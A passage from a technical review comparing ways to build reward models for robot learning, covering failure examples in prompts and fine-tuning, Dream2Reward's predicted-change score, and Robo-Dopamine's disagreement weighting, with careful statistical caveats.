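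In the policy experiments, Fang and colleagues added the model's progress score to the task's own success signal. A real arm trained this way succeeded 80% of the time at stacking cups and 70% at putting a ball in a basket, compared with 60% and 40% when trained on the success signal alone. Each figure comes from only 10 trials. Across both tasks, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 trials with the progress score and 10 of 20 without it, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about 19% of the time. They also didn't train a policy with the version of the model trained without failures, so the policy results can't show that the failures helped.

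### Showing failures in the prompt

An engineer can give a general-purpose VLM examples of failure without retraining it. Tian and colleagues tested this with GVL, which asks GPT-5 to score shuffled frames. They first added written descriptions of common failures for each task, then videos of real failures, and finally scores for every frame of a failed attempt.

No person had scored the individual frames, so Tian and colleagues had GPT-5 score the same pair of attempts ten times. They kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference between the two attempts, and used the scores for the less preferred attempt as the example.

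Written descriptions barely helped. Adding videos improved agreement with human rankings by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick and place, where failures tend to be obvious. On pouring and tool use, videos alone were not enough, but adding the frame scores improved results by about 10%. When the robot dropped a wiper in one video, GPT-5 sharply lowered its scores at that moment only if the prompt included frame scores.

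The descriptions came from evaluators' comments on the test tasks, so some of the improvement may reflect hints about those particular attempts. Tian and colleagues also didn't train a policy with the improved scores.

Thiruvenkadam and colleagues tried something similar with GPT-4o and found almost no improvement, whichever kind of failure they put in the prompt. They gave five examples per task, each with one overall score. Tian and colleagues got their largest gains from frame-by-frame scores, so the use of single overall scores could explain the difference, but so could GPT-4o being an older model.

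### Which failures are worth collecting

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in experiments by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues. They compared four sources of failures on five tasks with a real robot arm. They measured how well the fine-tuned versions of Robometer ranked attempts, using 250 recordings of two policies that had produced none of the training data.

| Source of failures | Cost per example | Effect of using more per task |
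|---|---|---|
| A person moves the arm through a failure, and the arm repeats it on camera | Highest | Not tested beyond 5 |
| The starting policy attempts the task | About half as much time to collect | 10 are about as good as 5 guided failures; 20 are worse than no fine-tuning |
| A person fails at the task by hand | Low, with no robot needed | Little change from 5 to 20 |
| Scripted failures in a simulated copy of the scene | Almost none after building the scene | Best at 10; worse than no fine-tuning at 25 to 30 |

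With five examples per task from each source, the guided failures helped most. The videos of human hands came second in ranking, ahead of the policy's own attempts, even though they show no robot.

Either too many examples or longer training could have caused the decline in the last column. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues ran three training steps for every recording, so larger sets also meant longer training. Repeating the comparison with a fixed number of steps would separate the two explanations.

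With five simulated examples per task, a plain simulation without textures worked as well as a detailed reconstruction of the real scene. With ten, the detailed version worked even better, while the plain one worked worse than no fine-tuning. The two versions also used different physics simulators, so appearance may not fully explain the results.

For the policy experiments, Thiruvenkadam and colleagues chose the best-performing amount of data from each source. All four fine-tuned versions of Robometer led to higher average success than the original. The weakest version led to 36 successes in 60 trials, compared with 24 for the original, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The version fine-tuned on guided failures did best, with 44 successes, but its lead over the weakest version could easily be due to chance. These calculations don't account for variation between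 training runs.

In cup stacking, one of the three tasks, training with the original, unadapted Robometer lowered success from 45% to 5%. Some cups were already stacked at the start, and Robometer gave a score of about 0.5 before anything had moved. A constant score of 0.5 would not explain the drop, because the reward also subtracted 1 per step until success. Each step would still have had a net reward of −0.5, so finishing early would have given a higher total reward. The scores probably also changed in misleading ways during the attempts, or training became unstable.

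A person provided the success signal in all these runs, and Robometer added only the progress score. The results show that fine-tuning made Robometer's scores more useful, or at least less harmful. Thiruvenkadam and colleagues didn't train a policy on the human signal alone, so the results don't show that the fine-tuned scores were better than no progress score.

### Predicting the next successful change

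Dream2Reward needs no examples of failure in training. Zhang and colleagues trained it on successful or demonstration-style videos of robots and human hands. Given the instruction and the last four frames, it predicts what the scene should look like half a second later if the attempt is going well. It then compares this prediction with what happened.

An image encoder first turns each image into a vector. Let $v$ be the predicted change in this vector and $u$ the actual change. The model measures how well their sizes agree with

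$$m = e^{-|\log(\|u\|/\|v\|)|},$$

which is simply the shorter length divided by the longer one. The score combines this with the cosine of the angle between the two changes:

$$r = \operatorname{clip}\big(m\cos(u,v) - 0.3\,(1-m),\; -1,\; 1\big).$$

Suppose the scene changes in roughly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.8, but only half as much as predicted. Then $m$ is 0.5 and the score is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The table gives other cases.

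| Actual change | Cosine | Size relative to prediction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Roughly right, but too small | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Almost none | any | near 0 | −0.30 |
| Opposite direction | −1 | 1 | −1.00 |
| Opposite direction, much too large | −1 | 10 | −0.37 |

The model can therefore give low scores to a stall, a drop or a movement in the wrong direction without having seen an example of that failure. It can also wrongly penalize a necessary pause or an unusual but valid way of doing the task. Because the vector describes the whole image, the model could also miss that the drawer stayed shut if the arm moved as expected.

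The last row of the table points to another weakness, because the size factor $m$ also shrinks the penalty for moving the wrong way. If a robot opens a drawer in ten steps that match the prediction, it earns 10. It could then lose only 0.37 by slamming the drawer shut in one step, so it could earn more by repeating the cycle than by finishing. Potential-based shaping would prevent the robot from gaining reward this way, but this reward doesn't have that form. Zhang and colleagues did not observe this problem, and the policies they trained in LIBERO learned their tasks, but it is still a risk.

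On Dream2Reward's 400 real recordings, its AUC for detecting failures was 0.95, compared with 0.93 for Robometer. Using only the direction or only the size gave 0.92, and removing the instruction lowered it to 0.80.

Mixing human and policy recordings could have inflated these figures, because only 34 of the 234 successes came from the policy that produced all the failures. If Dream2Reward ranked every human demonstration above every failure, it could reach an overall AUC of 0.95 with an AUC of only about 0.66 on the policy's own attempts. For Robometer, the corresponding minimum is 0.52, close to guessing. The true values may be much higher, but Zhang and colleagues don't report them. They matter because training a policy requires a reward that distinguishes that policy's good attempts from its bad ones.

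They also used the scores to train real-robot policies from fixed recordings. Over four tasks with 50 trials each, the policies succeeded 34.5% of the time with Dream2Reward, 28.0% with Robometer and 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine. The starting policy, which only imitated demonstrations, succeeded 17.0% of the time. Dream2Reward's improvement over imitation is clear, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as its lead over Robometer about one time in five.

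### Reducing the weight of doubtful scores

Robo-Dopamine includes a check that is meant to limit the damage from bad scores. Tan and colleagues estimate progress in two ways. The forward estimate $p_F$ compares the current image with the start of the task, and the backward estimate $p_B$ compares it with an image of the goal. If the two disagree, the model may be looking at something unfamiliar, and the system relies less on the new score. A simple weight that works this way is

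$$w = e^{-\alpha (p_F - p_B)^2},$$

where $\alpha$ determines how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. With $\alpha = 10$, estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 give a weight of 0.20, so only a fifth of the apparent progress would count.

If the robot holds a plug just beside the socket and the arm hides the gap from the camera, both estimates could be 0.9. The weight would then be 1, and the false progress would count in full. This kind of error is likely because both estimates come from the same network and the same current image. The weight measures disagreement between the estimates, which is only a rough guide to whether the score is wrong. The weight can also reduce a correct reward when only one estimate is wrong.

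Robo-Dopamine's check requires only a goal image and some extra computation, not failure data. The complete system trained good policies on real robots, but its overall success rate doesn't show how much the check contributed.

Tian and colleagues object more broadly to using uncertainty in place of failure data. A false positive is a high score for bad behavior, so it is very hard to estimate a model's false positive rate from successful examples alone. A threshold chosen from those examples might reject unusual successes and still accept common failures.

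### Are real failures necessary?

Tian and colleagues argue that reliable reward models need data from real failures, because altered successes can't replace it. They consider simulated failures a useful supplement, although simulations have inaccurate physics and omit rare events that nobody thought to include. Much of the data they want would take little extra work to collect, because robots already fail during routine testing and laboratories discard the recordings.

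Zhang and colleagues take the opposite approach, arguing that successful demonstrations already contain a detailed standard for comparison because they show how the scene should change from one moment to the next. A model that has learned these changes can penalize departures from them without the type of failure being specified in advance.

Neither group's main experiment shows whether artificial failures can replace real ones. Tian and colleagues compared prompts with and without real failures, but they didn't test artificial ones. Zhang and colleagues compared Dream2Reward with models that differ from it in architecture and training data as well as in their use of failures. A better test would train the same model with real failures, artificial failures or none, then train policies with each version.

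The four-source comparison by Thiruvenkadam and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Failures performed by human hands or scripted in a simulator led to policies nearly as good as those from failures on the real arm, which is evidence against the claim that only real robot failures work. But they started from Robometer, which had already learned from many real failures, so the human and simulated examples may have worked only because they adapted that knowledge to a new scene.

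Real failures can also lack variety. The real failures that Lee and colleagues used all came from one robot platform, and without artificial failures their model did well only on new attempts from that platform. Since the rest of the benchmark contained many artificial failures, this result supports using varied training data more than it supports using artificial failures specifically.

There is a stronger case for testing reward models on real failures than for training on them. Zhang and colleagues trained Dream2Reward without any real failures, but used 166 to measure how well it detected them. Real failures are also needed to check how often a success threshold misclassifies them as successes. Preferably, these failures come from the policy that will be trained on the reward.

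Even a large collection of real failures can omit the kind a reward model needs to recognize. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, Robometer still rewarded the wrong drawer, although it had learned from many failed attempts. Their re-rendered reward largely fixed that error without any new failure data.
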